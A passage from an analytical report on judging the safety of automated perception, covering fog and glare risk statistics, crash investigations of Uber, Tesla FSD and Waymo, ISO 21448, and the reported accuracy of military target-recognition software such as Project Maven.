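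Safety engineers speak of a common-cause failure when one event disables several parts that were meant to back each other up. Take a camera and a lidar that each miss half of all objects in dense fog and 0.5% otherwise, in a place with dense fog 1% of the time. Each misses about 1% overall, so someone who assumed independence would expect both to miss 1 object in 10,000. The actual share is

$$0.01 \times 0.5^2 + 0.99 \times 0.005^2 \approx 0.0025,$$

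or 1 in 400, even though the sensors err independently within each kind of weather. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, list common causes besides weather. Software may deliver old frames, or vibration may shift the sensors' alignment while each one still appears healthy on its own.

A fleet that runs one model has the same weakness on a larger scale. If each of 1,000 vans has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious perception failure on any day, and the failures are independent, the fleet averages one failure a day and its operator soon learns of the problem. If the failures instead come from a kind of snow that falls one day in 1,000 and causes every van to fail, the average is the same, but the operator goes nearly three years on average without a failure and then has 1,000 in one day.

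### When to act on a detection

Someone has to weigh the harm of acting wrongly against the harm of wrongly doing nothing. Let $p$ be the true probability that a detected object is a real target, $C_F$ the harm from acting when it isn't, and $C_M$ the harm from not acting when it is. A miss is then as bad as $C_M/C_F$ false alarms, so by Taylor and colleagues' rule for keeping a box, acting is the less harmful choice when

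$$p \ge \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

For a car, acting means braking. If hitting a pedestrian is 50 times as harmful as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever $p$ is at least 1/51, or about 2%. For a weapon, acting means firing. If striking a civilian vehicle is 50 times as harmful as letting a military one go, the weapon should fire only when $p$ is at least 50/51, or about 98%. An object that is 70% likely to be a real target should make the car brake and the weapon hold fire. (A gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles is closer to the car, because holding fire may cost the crew their lives.)

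The evidence needed to reach 98% depends on how common the targets are. In terms of odds, the rule becomes

$$\frac{r}{f} \ge \frac{C_F}{C_M} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

For the weapon, the right side is 50 × 19 = 950 before the drone moves and 50 × 99 = 4,950 afterward, but the detector supplies only 45 before the move and 10 after it. To make up the difference, a second source of evidence would have to be 21 times as likely to indicate "military" for a military vehicle as for a civilian one before the move, and 495 times as likely after it. Its errors would also have to be independent of the detector's.

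The ratio of harms depends partly on whether the driver can correct the error. In the hazard analysis for SMIRK, a missed pedestrian is the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake. Needless braking can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it. If an attentive driver brakes in time for 90% of the pedestrians the detector misses, the ratio falls from 50 to 5 and the threshold rises from 2% to 17%. A driverless version of the car with the same detector would need the 2% threshold.

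A car could avoid having to identify objects by braking for everything its laser senses. Ferreira and colleagues consider this too conservative, because the car would stop so often that it would be much less useful. Brief false alarms are less dangerous than long ones. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) calculated that if a false alarm makes a car brake hard for one second at 130 km/h, a severe collision follows only if the car behind is less than 20 m away.

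*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) points out that accidents are much more dangerous with a weapon that kills when it works correctly than with a machine that does harm only when it malfunctions. But no test of a detector can supply the ratio of harms, so the people responsible for the machine have to choose that ratio and defend it.

### From a miss to a crash

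Most misses hurt nobody, because the object is far away or the car isn't heading for it. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, break the risk into parts that engineers can estimate separately. In simplified notation, for one type of dangerous situation,

$$P(\text{crash}) = E \times \Big(\sum_c w_c\, m_c\Big) \times k.$$

Here $E$ is exposure (how often the car gets into the situation), $w_c$ is the share of those occasions with condition $c$, $m_c$ is the chance of a dangerous run of misses in that condition, and $k$ is the chance that such a run ends in a crash.

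In one analysis, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h with a lidar detector running ten times a second. By this analysis, a crash requires the detector to miss at least 14 of up to 55 frames. The analysis treats crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 m, as a separate condition.

| | Uncrowded | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Test images with a vehicle ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
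| Upper bound on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of 14 or more misses at that bound | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Upper bound on the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the risk | 0.0000112 | 0.0000886 |

The contributions add up to about 0.0001, or one dangerous run in 10,000 approaches, and the researchers assume that every such run ends in a crash. Crowded scenes account for 89% of the total, even though the detector missed slightly fewer vehicles in them than in other scenes. The upper bound for crowded scenes is high because there were only 67 test images, so collecting more would probably be the easiest way to lower the estimate.

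The calculation assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues warn that this assumption fails for unusual cars, which a detector may miss in every frame. If 1 in 1,000 stopped vehicles were missed this way, they would add 0.001 to the risk, ten times the total above.

Exposure varies with speed. Oboril and colleagues estimated it from drone recordings of German motorways. Drivers travelling at 80–100 km/h were in a situation where missing the vehicle ahead could cause a collision 30.8% of the time. The figure was 17.6% at 100–130 km/h and 11.5% at 130–180 km/h. Weighted by the time spent at each speed, the average is

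$$0.234 \times 0.308 + 0.640 \times 0.176 + 0.126 \times 0.115 \approx 0.199.$$

So about one in five potentially severe misses would come at a dangerous moment. People driving on these motorways have a severe accident about once in 130,000 hours. To match them, a perception system could make at most one potentially severe miss in roughly 26,000 hours. An automated car that kept a longer distance than human drivers do could miss more often and still match them.

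The result also depends on what counts as one error. In a demonstration with a lidar detector, the researchers found three severe misses in 1.4 hours of recordings, lasting 17 frames in total. They counted each frame as an error, which gives 17/1.4 × 0.199 = 2.4 severe collisions an hour. Counting each miss once would give 0.43. Both figures are far too high for a real car, because the demonstration used a single research detector and assumed that every vehicle ahead was stationary. The researchers acknowledge that their model ignores how long an error lasts.

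Exposure was lower at high speed, but a late detection does more damage there. With one second to react and braking at 6 m/s², a car that detects a pedestrian at 25 m hits the person at

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2 \times 6 \times (25 - v)},$$

with $v$ in metres per second. From 40 km/h, the car stops with almost 4 m to spare. It hits the pedestrian at 28 km/h if it was travelling at 50, and at 48 km/h if it was travelling at 60.

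The last factor is the chance of recovery. In some experiments in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), the driving software failed to handle a hazard safely in 1 in 1,000 cases after a perception failure and in 1 in a million after a correct detection. The first rate had little effect on overall safety, because perception failures were rare. Fog changes this. If perception fails on 0.1% of hazards, the chance of an accident per hazard is

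$$0.001 \times 0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.000001 \approx 0.000002.$$

If it fails on 30% of them, the chance is about 0.0003, which is 150 times as high. Recovery may also become less likely in fog, since other drivers and pedestrians see less too.

### What a clean record proves

Patel and Jung's requirement of 299 error-free recordings for a 1% limit follows from a general rule for $n$ independent trials without a failure. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance of no failures is $(1-q)^n$, or roughly $e^{-qn}$. This falls to 5% when $qn = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3$, so with 95% confidence the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. Gottschalk and colleagues apply this rule to German roads, which had about one death per 250 million km in 2019. Showing that automated cars do no worse would take 750 million km without a death.

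Now take a delivery fleet that passes one million pedestrians without hitting any, 300 of them in snow. The overall failure rate is at most about 3 in a million, but for snow the limit is 3/300, or 1%. The other 999,700 encounters don't improve it. Let $w$ be the share of encounters in snow. The overall limit allows for the possibility that all failures happen in snow, so it implies only that

$$q_{\text{snow}} \le \frac{3/n}{w} = \frac{3}{wn},$$

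and $wn$ is simply the number of encounters in snow. If the fleet moves to a city where a fifth of encounters are in snow, snow alone could contribute a failure rate of 0.2 × 1% = 0.2%, more than 600 times the overall limit in the old city. The same caution applies to totals such as Waymo's crash statistics or an army's recorded accuracy, which reflect the mix of conditions in which the systems operated.

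The trials must also be independent. If the 300 encounters came from six snowstorms, and the type of snow determines whether the detector works, there were only six trials. For so few trials, the exact limit is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is 0.39 for six storms. A weapon that worked throughout one dust storm has had only one trial, so it could still fail in up to 95% of dust storms.

Redundancy does not remove the need for so much data, because the subsystems' errors must be shown to be nearly uncorrelated. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that directly proving a perception system safer than people would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames, at a cost of more than a trillion euros. If the system may fail at a rate of at most $q$, two independent subsystems could each fail at a rate of $\sqrt{q}$, and the number of frames would drop to 52 million. But this works only if the correlation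 between their errors is no larger than about $\sqrt{q}$. The uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of frames, so confirming this takes on the order of $1/q$ frames, about as many as the direct test needs.

Evidence from before the trials can reduce the number needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses Bayes' rule to combine such evidence with road tests. Suppose engineers are 90% sure beforehand that the failure rate in snow is 1 in 100,000, and think that otherwise it is 1%. After 300 encounters without a failure, their confidence rises to

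$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.99999^{300}}{0.9 \times 0.99999^{300} + 0.1 \times 0.99^{300}} \approx 0.995.$$

If the worse possibility is instead a rate of 0.1%, their confidence rises only to 92%, because 300 encounters can hardly rule out a rate that low. Most of that confidence comes from the initial 90%, so the engineers need good grounds for it, such as staged trials in snow rather than a long record in clear weather.

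## Judging automated road vehicles in poor visibility and unfamiliar scenes

When an automated car hits someone, the crash alone doesn't show which part of the system failed. The perception system may have missed the person, or the software that predicts movements and plans the car's path may have mishandled a correct detection. A human supervisor, if there was one, may have looked away. Each fault needs a different repair, and a planner's mistake in clear weather isn't evidence of how well a detector works in fog.

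An assessor who has the car's log can use it to establish when a sensor first detected the object, when the software labelled it correctly and predicted its path, when the car braked, and when it warned the driver. At each point, the assessor compares the distance left with the distance the car needs to stop. The failure under way when the distance left fell below the stopping distance made the crash unavoidable for the car.

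### A pedestrian with a changing label

On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car had a lidar, eight radars and ten cameras, and its software reported no sensor failures. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed events from the car's data. The table is based on NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, except for the last row, which comes from WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

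| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
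| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's way |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane and that an "other" object would stay put. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It never labelled the woman a pedestrian, and each time it changed her label, it lost the evidence that she was moving sideways.

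The planner also capped braking at 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. When it predicted an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared the car would react violently to false alarms.

Under these limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop from 45 mph, or 62 m with the delay, which it would cover in 3.1 seconds at that speed. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction at any time in the next 2.5 seconds would have let the car stop in time, even with the delay. By 1.2 seconds before impact, braking immediately within the limits would have reduced the impact speed only from the 39 mph that NTSB recorded to about 36 mph. The delay therefore made little difference in this crash, because by the time it began, the label had kept changing for so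 long that the car could no longer stop in time.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) nevertheless gives the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been glancing down towards her phone and looked up about a second before impact. NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least hit her more slowly. It also faulted Uber for poor oversight of operators and for switching off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. The operator's lapse may explain why this woman died, but someone deciding whether to run the same software without an operator should give more weight to the unstable label and the discarded positions, which extra sensors would not have fixed.

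### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's problem began at an earlier stage, when the software lost track of vehicles or never detected them. Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. It uses only cameras to perceive the road ahead.

In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) cites four crashes in which a Tesla entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, when it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and NHTSA's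 *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists six more incidents for review.

The death occurred in late November 2023 on Interstate 17 in Arizona. According to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*, 71-year-old Johna Story had left her vehicle to help direct traffic around cars that had crashed in blinding sun glare. A Tesla Model Y using FSD then struck her at high speed. Carscoops reports that video from the car shows direct sunlight obscuring the road. Police did not charge the driver because the sun had been in the driver's eyes, according to CTV News' *U.S. to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*.

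According to the police explanation, glare seems to have impaired the camera and the driver at once, a common-cause failure that shows a weakness in using a driver as the camera's backup. The glare also complicates any comparison with human drivers, since people had just crashed at the same place in the same light.

The defect NHTSA alleges is in FSD's degradation detection system, a runtime monitor that is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Both perception and the monitor therefore failed in those crashes, and a timely warning might have kept the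 perception failure from causing harm.

At 75 mph, a common limit on rural interstates, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 144 m to stop. To avoid a stationary car, that driver needs a warning at least 4.3 seconds before reaching it. A driver who takes 10 seconds to resume control needs the warning 12.8 seconds ahead, when the car is about 430 m away. Most detectors couldn't find a car at that range even in clear air. A useful warning therefore has to respond to the glare or fog itself, before any obstacle appears.

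Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This implies no effect on the other six. NHTSA is concerned about both the original monitor and the updated one.

The nine crashes among 3.2 million cars can't be turned into a crash rate without knowing how far the cars drove in glare, fog or dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but this won't separate clear conditions from poor ones. The count may also be too low. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office says Tesla may also miss crashes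 severe enough to disable a car's communications, because those cars send it no data.

### Radar and the July 2026 letter

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that it did so against its engineers' advice. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), written by the site's editor, a frequent critic of Tesla, quotes private messages from Elon Musk, the company's chief executive. Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but argued that no such radar existed and that ordinary radar made the combined signal worse.

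Radar would probably have returned an echo from the vehicles that FSD missed. The car still might not have braked, because software for low-resolution radar often ignores echoes from stationary objects to avoid false alarms. So the crashes alone don't show how many of them the old radar would have prevented.

Tesla may hold better evidence. On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent the company a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that refers to a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla submitted the document earlier in the investigation, and NHTSA now wants the emails, test records and safety assessments behind it, as well as an account of how it relates to design changes. NHTSA describes the document as apparently relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only perception. Electrek's editor thinks it almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar detects what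 cameras miss, but he is guessing from the title. If the test records compare the same scenes with and without radar, they could do much to settle the question.

Other requests in the letter would be useful to any assessor. NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. An engineer could use those distances to calculate a safe speed for each condition. NHTSA also asks how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and disengage, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. It asks for counts of the monitor's correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and for the number of the monitor's training examples that contain fog, glare or dust.

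The letter also covers driver supervision. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks for the reasons and any safety tests. NHTSA also lists 15 public statements by Tesla or Musk and asks whether each one implies that FSD is more capable than it is. In one, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video about its trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes that has little reason to be ready to take over when the road turns toward the sun.

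Tesla says that FSD needs active supervision and that the company has improved the cameras. On an earnings call in April 2025, it announced "direct photon-counting", which it called a breakthrough that eliminates the effect of glare. If this means using the sensor's raw counts, it could recover detail that later processing throws away, but not detail from pixels that have reached their maximum. Tesla didn't immediately comment on the upgraded investigation, according to TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026). In April 2026, its executives said it had changed the cameras on older cars and was still working with the agency. Tesla has also settled a lawsuit by Story's daughter on undisclosed terms.

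NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to submit eight of its answers, including the one on radar. By early December 2026 the agency had announced neither a recall nor an end to the case. Electrek says an engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months, so this one could run until September 2027. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla doesn't recall the cars, a panel would decide whether to force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*.

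### Crash reports that leave the cause open

People outside the company and the agency rarely see enough to tell one kind of failure from another. Under a federal order, carmakers must report certain serious crashes if driver assistance was engaged within 30 seconds of impact, as Electrek explains, but a report doesn't mean the assistance caused the crash. In Texas, a Tesla crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that investigators found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, Tesla's simpler assistance system. Counting every crash with assistance engaged as a perception failure would misclassify this one.

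Other cases are harder to classify. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons. The cars might have stopped for objects that weren't there, because a monitor correctly detected that the cameras were blocked, or for a reason unrelated to perception. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports the same problem of redacted federal records in November.

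Drivers' complaints also provide a record of needless braking. On the day it sent the July letter, NHTSA closed an investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). In the letter, NHTSA asks what Tesla has done to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether this changed the number of misses. NHTSA is right to ask about misses, since a higher threshold would reduce needless braking but increase misses.

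### Waymo's average and its freeway failure

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, analyzed more than 270 million miles that its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel through June 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that Waymo found its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. After the ban, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets.

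The car that tried to get around the patrol cars had probably detected them, but it seems to have treated them as obstacles to pass when they were there to stop traffic. A car could make this error even if its detector had a perfect AP score, because a box labelled "car" doesn't include the reason the car is parked across a lane. The cars that entered the closure may have missed the cones and signs, or detected them and planned a route through anyway, and only their logs could show which. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the US Department of Transportation had already urged developers to stop driverless cars from interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances.

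The 82% figure and the freeway failure are compatible. Let $b_c$ be the share of human drivers' injury crashes that would occur in condition $c$ if they drove the same miles. Let $R_c$ be the automated cars' injury-crash rate in that condition, divided by the human rate there. The overall ratio is

$$R = \sum_c b_c R_c = 0.18.$$

Suppose that construction closures account for 1% of human injury crashes, and that automated cars are five times as dangerous as people there. Closures then contribute 0.05 to the overall ratio of the cars' crash rate to the human rate, and that ratio is still 0.18 if the cars' rate is about 13% of the human rate everywhere else. If the cars had no injury crashes anywhere else, they could be 18 times as dangerous as people in closures and the ratio would be the same. The average is therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars have been safer over the mix of trips they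 made, but very weak evidence about a condition that accounts for 1% of the risk.

The freeway incidents also would not have changed the figure, even if they had happened before the end of June, because nobody was hurt. An assessor who wants early evidence about rare scenes has to count near misses and mistakes as well as crashes.

The comparison also depends on when the cars drive. If a company parks its fleet in storms and the human figures include storm crashes, part of the reduction in crashes comes from not driving in storms. This keeps passengers safer but provides no evidence that the cars can handle a storm. The distance driven is also too short to compare death rates precisely, because at the US average of roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only three or four deaths over that distance.

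Tesla has drawn a bolder conclusion from mileage, claiming in one post on NHTSA's list that its fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and that FSD therefore "can react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". But most of those miles are ordinary, and the Tesla crashes under investigation happened in conditions far more common than the strange scenarios Tesla describes.

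### The operational design domain

An automated system's operational design domain is the roads, places, speeds, weather and light in which its developers intend it to operate. Developers can define this domain to exclude conditions that the car handles badly.

Uber's test cars in Tempe had such a domain. It covered mapped urban and rural roads at up to 45 mph, in any light and in most weather, but excluded highways, heavy rain and snow. The software would not engage off the mapped routes, but the operator had to enforce the weather limits. The fatal crash happened inside the domain, on a dry, mapped road at a permitted speed. Uber had listed the conditions in which the car could drive but had not made sure that it could handle someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

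For a domain to protect people, the machine or someone supervising it must also be able to tell where the domain ends. Maps make this easy for roads, so California's freeway ban is simple to enforce, though it is blunt because city streets have construction closures too. The limits are much harder to detect for fog and dust, which have no fixed boundary and which runtime monitors often miss. Glare is easier than fog or dust but harder than roads. The sun's position can be calculated from the time and place, so software with access to the car's route could slow the car before a bend brings the sun in front of the cameras.

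The limit also has to include a margin for recognising the change and slowing down. A car that needs 144 m to stop is already going too fast when it enters a dust cloud where it can see only 40 m.

For driver assistance, a maker may leave the domain so wide that it excludes very little. In another post quoted in the letter, Tesla wrote that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions". NHTSA is in effect asking the company to set the limits after the fact. It asks in which kinds of poor visibility FSD keeps driving, in which it hands over to the driver, and which it can't recognise. The driver must recognise the last group unaided, and glare may prevent that.

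### ISO 21448

A car can fail in conditions it was designed for even when no part is broken. The automotive standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers systems that work as built but can still cause harm, such as a working camera dazzled by the sun. It also covers misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee. Its older companion, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a failed sensor or a software fault.

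Engineers who follow the standard look for triggering conditions, such as glare, and the weakness each one exposes. They classify scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not. If a scenario is known to be hazardous, they change the system's design or restrict its use, then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They use road trials, simulation and deliberate searches to find unknown hazards. They continue until they can argue that the risk from undiscovered hazards is also acceptable, and they keep watching for new hazards after the car goes on sale.

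Glare was a known hazard for cameras long before 2021. Under this process, a manufacturer that relies only on cameras would have to show that its monitor, its alerts and the driver together reduce the risk enough. Much of the evidence NHTSA has requested from Tesla is of this kind. Distraction is also a known hazard. Musk shared a video of a driver making espresso with FSD engaged and the seat reclined too far to reach the wheel. It would be hard to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable, and the agency has asked Tesla which kinds of misuse it considered.

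The standard sets out a process but no universal pass mark, so developers have to choose and defend an acceptable level of risk. US regulations don't require them to follow it. A software update can also mean that earlier test results no longer hold, since a change that improves performance in glare may worsen it in dust.

The greatest difficulty is to estimate the risk from hazards that nobody has thought of. Statisticians have a partial answer in the Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose engineers have logged $N$ hazardous encounters and sorted them by type, and $N_1$ of the types have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next hazardous encounter will be of a new type is then roughly

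$$P(\text{new type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}.$$

If 60 types occurred only once in 1,000 logged encounters, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is about 6%. This estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the new types will be, and it depends on how finely the engineers divide them. A closure with cones and a closure with patrol cars might count as one type or two. The estimate is also valid only if future encounters come from the same mix of roads, weather and traffic as the logged ones. A company that has driven mostly on city streets can't use its log to estimate how often its vehicles will meet something new on a freeway, so it has to start a separate count there, preferably with a trained driver at the wheel.

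## Judging target recognition in weapons: tests and recorded strikes

A car company can log odd encounters on public roads until new ones become rare, but an army has much less chance to do this because the vehicles and tactics it most needs to record belong to an opponent it may not have fought yet. Outsiders who judge a weapon's perception system have to rely on a few published accuracy figures and journalists' reconstructions of a few strikes.

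### From suggesting a target to choosing one

Target recognition is object detection with military classes such as "tank" or "rocket launcher". The harm an error can do depends on how much of the decision people leave to the software.

In its most limited role, the software only suggests targets. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise at a US Army base in North Carolina, where a program scanned satellite images and proposed a target. Soldiers agreed that it was a tank (a decommissioned one), and the system then sent a message to a rocket launcher. The program came from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video. Its main product today is Maven Smart System, a platform by the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources on one map. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted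 Targeting*, the map outlines possible targets in yellow and places such as schools and hospitals in blue, and people review the results.

A false alarm in this role wastes some of an analyst's time, if the analyst really looks. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book *Project Maven* by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." At that pace, an analyst probably catches few errors.

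Software can also follow a target that a person has chosen. A drone pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software stores that patch of the image, searches each new frame for the most similar patch and steers towards it. The drone can then finish its attack even if jamming cuts the radio link. The software typically fails by switching targets. The vehicle looks larger and different as the drone approaches, so the software must keep updating the stored patch. If each update takes in a little background, the patch can slide onto a wall or another vehicle, and the drone hits that instead of the target the pilot chose.

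In the most autonomous role, people set an area and a list of object classes, and the software picks the object. Nobody sees the detection before the weapon acts on it, so a misidentification can lead straight to a strike. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, describes two American weapons of this kind: Goalkeeper, an explosive drone that can search for a target, and Whiplash, a jet ski loaded with explosives. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on these drones, although the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer.

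### Why war changes the images

When armies move, the background behind their targets changes. Maven's early images came largely from places where American drones were already flying, such as Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan. When the military used the software in the Philippines, the objects were different and the background was mostly green, as Manson told The Wire China. In Ukraine, the software was used on images with snow.

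Collecting the missing images is harder for a military than for a car company. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out that pedestrians and streetlights are much easier to photograph than Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles. A military may have many overhead pictures of an object and almost none from the side. According to *Point, click, destroy*, training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. When the Maven team wanted to build a submarine detector, it found that the navy's submarine-hunting planes wiped their hard drives after every mission.

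Labelling has also been a problem. Maven first relied on volunteers from the armed services, who labelled images inconsistently, and some wrote expletives on them. Manson told The Wire China that the agency that oversees part of the project now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Developers can fill gaps with artificial images, but these carry the same risk as simulated fog.

A long war also changes the objects. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, give the example of new uniforms, which make combatants harder to recognise. They offer no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. Concept shift can also affect vehicles, for example if fighters start to drive the same pickup trucks as farmers.

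Damage changes an object's appearance faster than any redesign does. The algorithms in Ukraine could not tell intact tanks from tanks that had lost their turrets. In a satellite image with 30 cm pixels, a tank 7 m long and 3.5 m wide covers about 23 by 12 pixels, and the turret takes up a good share of them. A detector that doesn't use the turret to identify tanks will report wrecks as live targets, while one that requires a turret will miss a damaged tank that can still drive. Either error also distorts the army's estimate of what its last strike achieved.

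Opponents also change conditions on purpose, by concealing targets and using decoys. A Ukrainian weapon maker told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting is effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". The maker was describing its own kind of product, and it conceded the main limitation. Concealment also lowers the detector's precision. If half the military vehicles in a district hide and the civilian ones don't, military vehicles make up a smaller share of visible traffic, so a larger share of the detector's military identifications will be wrong.

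### The Air Force test

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described the best-known test. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that an experimental program had done well when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The testers then switched to another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was then accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

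In the new conditions, the program's accuracy was 25% and its confidence in its own answers was 90%. The test is therefore evidence of very poor calibration as well as low accuracy. People often quote the result as a fall from 90% to 25%, but Simpson gave no figure for accuracy in the old conditions. If both numbers cover the same images, confidence exceeded accuracy by 65 percentage points, and an operator who discarded low-confidence answers would still have kept many wrong ones.

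The cause is less clear, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. A missile seen from the side has a long outline and perhaps a visible launcher, while from above it may be a thin line with a shadow, so the angle alone could explain much of the failure. Simpson blamed the training data. He didn't say how many images the test included, or whether 25% was the share of missiles found or the share of reports that were right. Without those details, the figure shows that a large failure is possible, but we can't use it to predict how another program will do.

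### Project Maven's figures

Most of the other public numbers concern Maven. In 2024 Bloomberg compared the software with soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army unit that helped to develop it. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the software, whose accuracy fell to about 30% in snow. Manson's book and interviews have since added figures for other places.

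| Conditions | Reported result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% | The Wire China |
| Comparison with soldiers | About 60%, against 84% for soldiers | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |
| Ukraine, long after deployment | Ten wrong detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |

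These figures all support the same conclusion, but they are not independent. Manson wrote both the book and Bloomberg's magazine article on Maven, and the other accounts draw on one of the two. Kraus praises Manson's neutrality but says the military may sometimes have given her a curated view. The Pentagon has published no test report that an outsider could use to check the figures.

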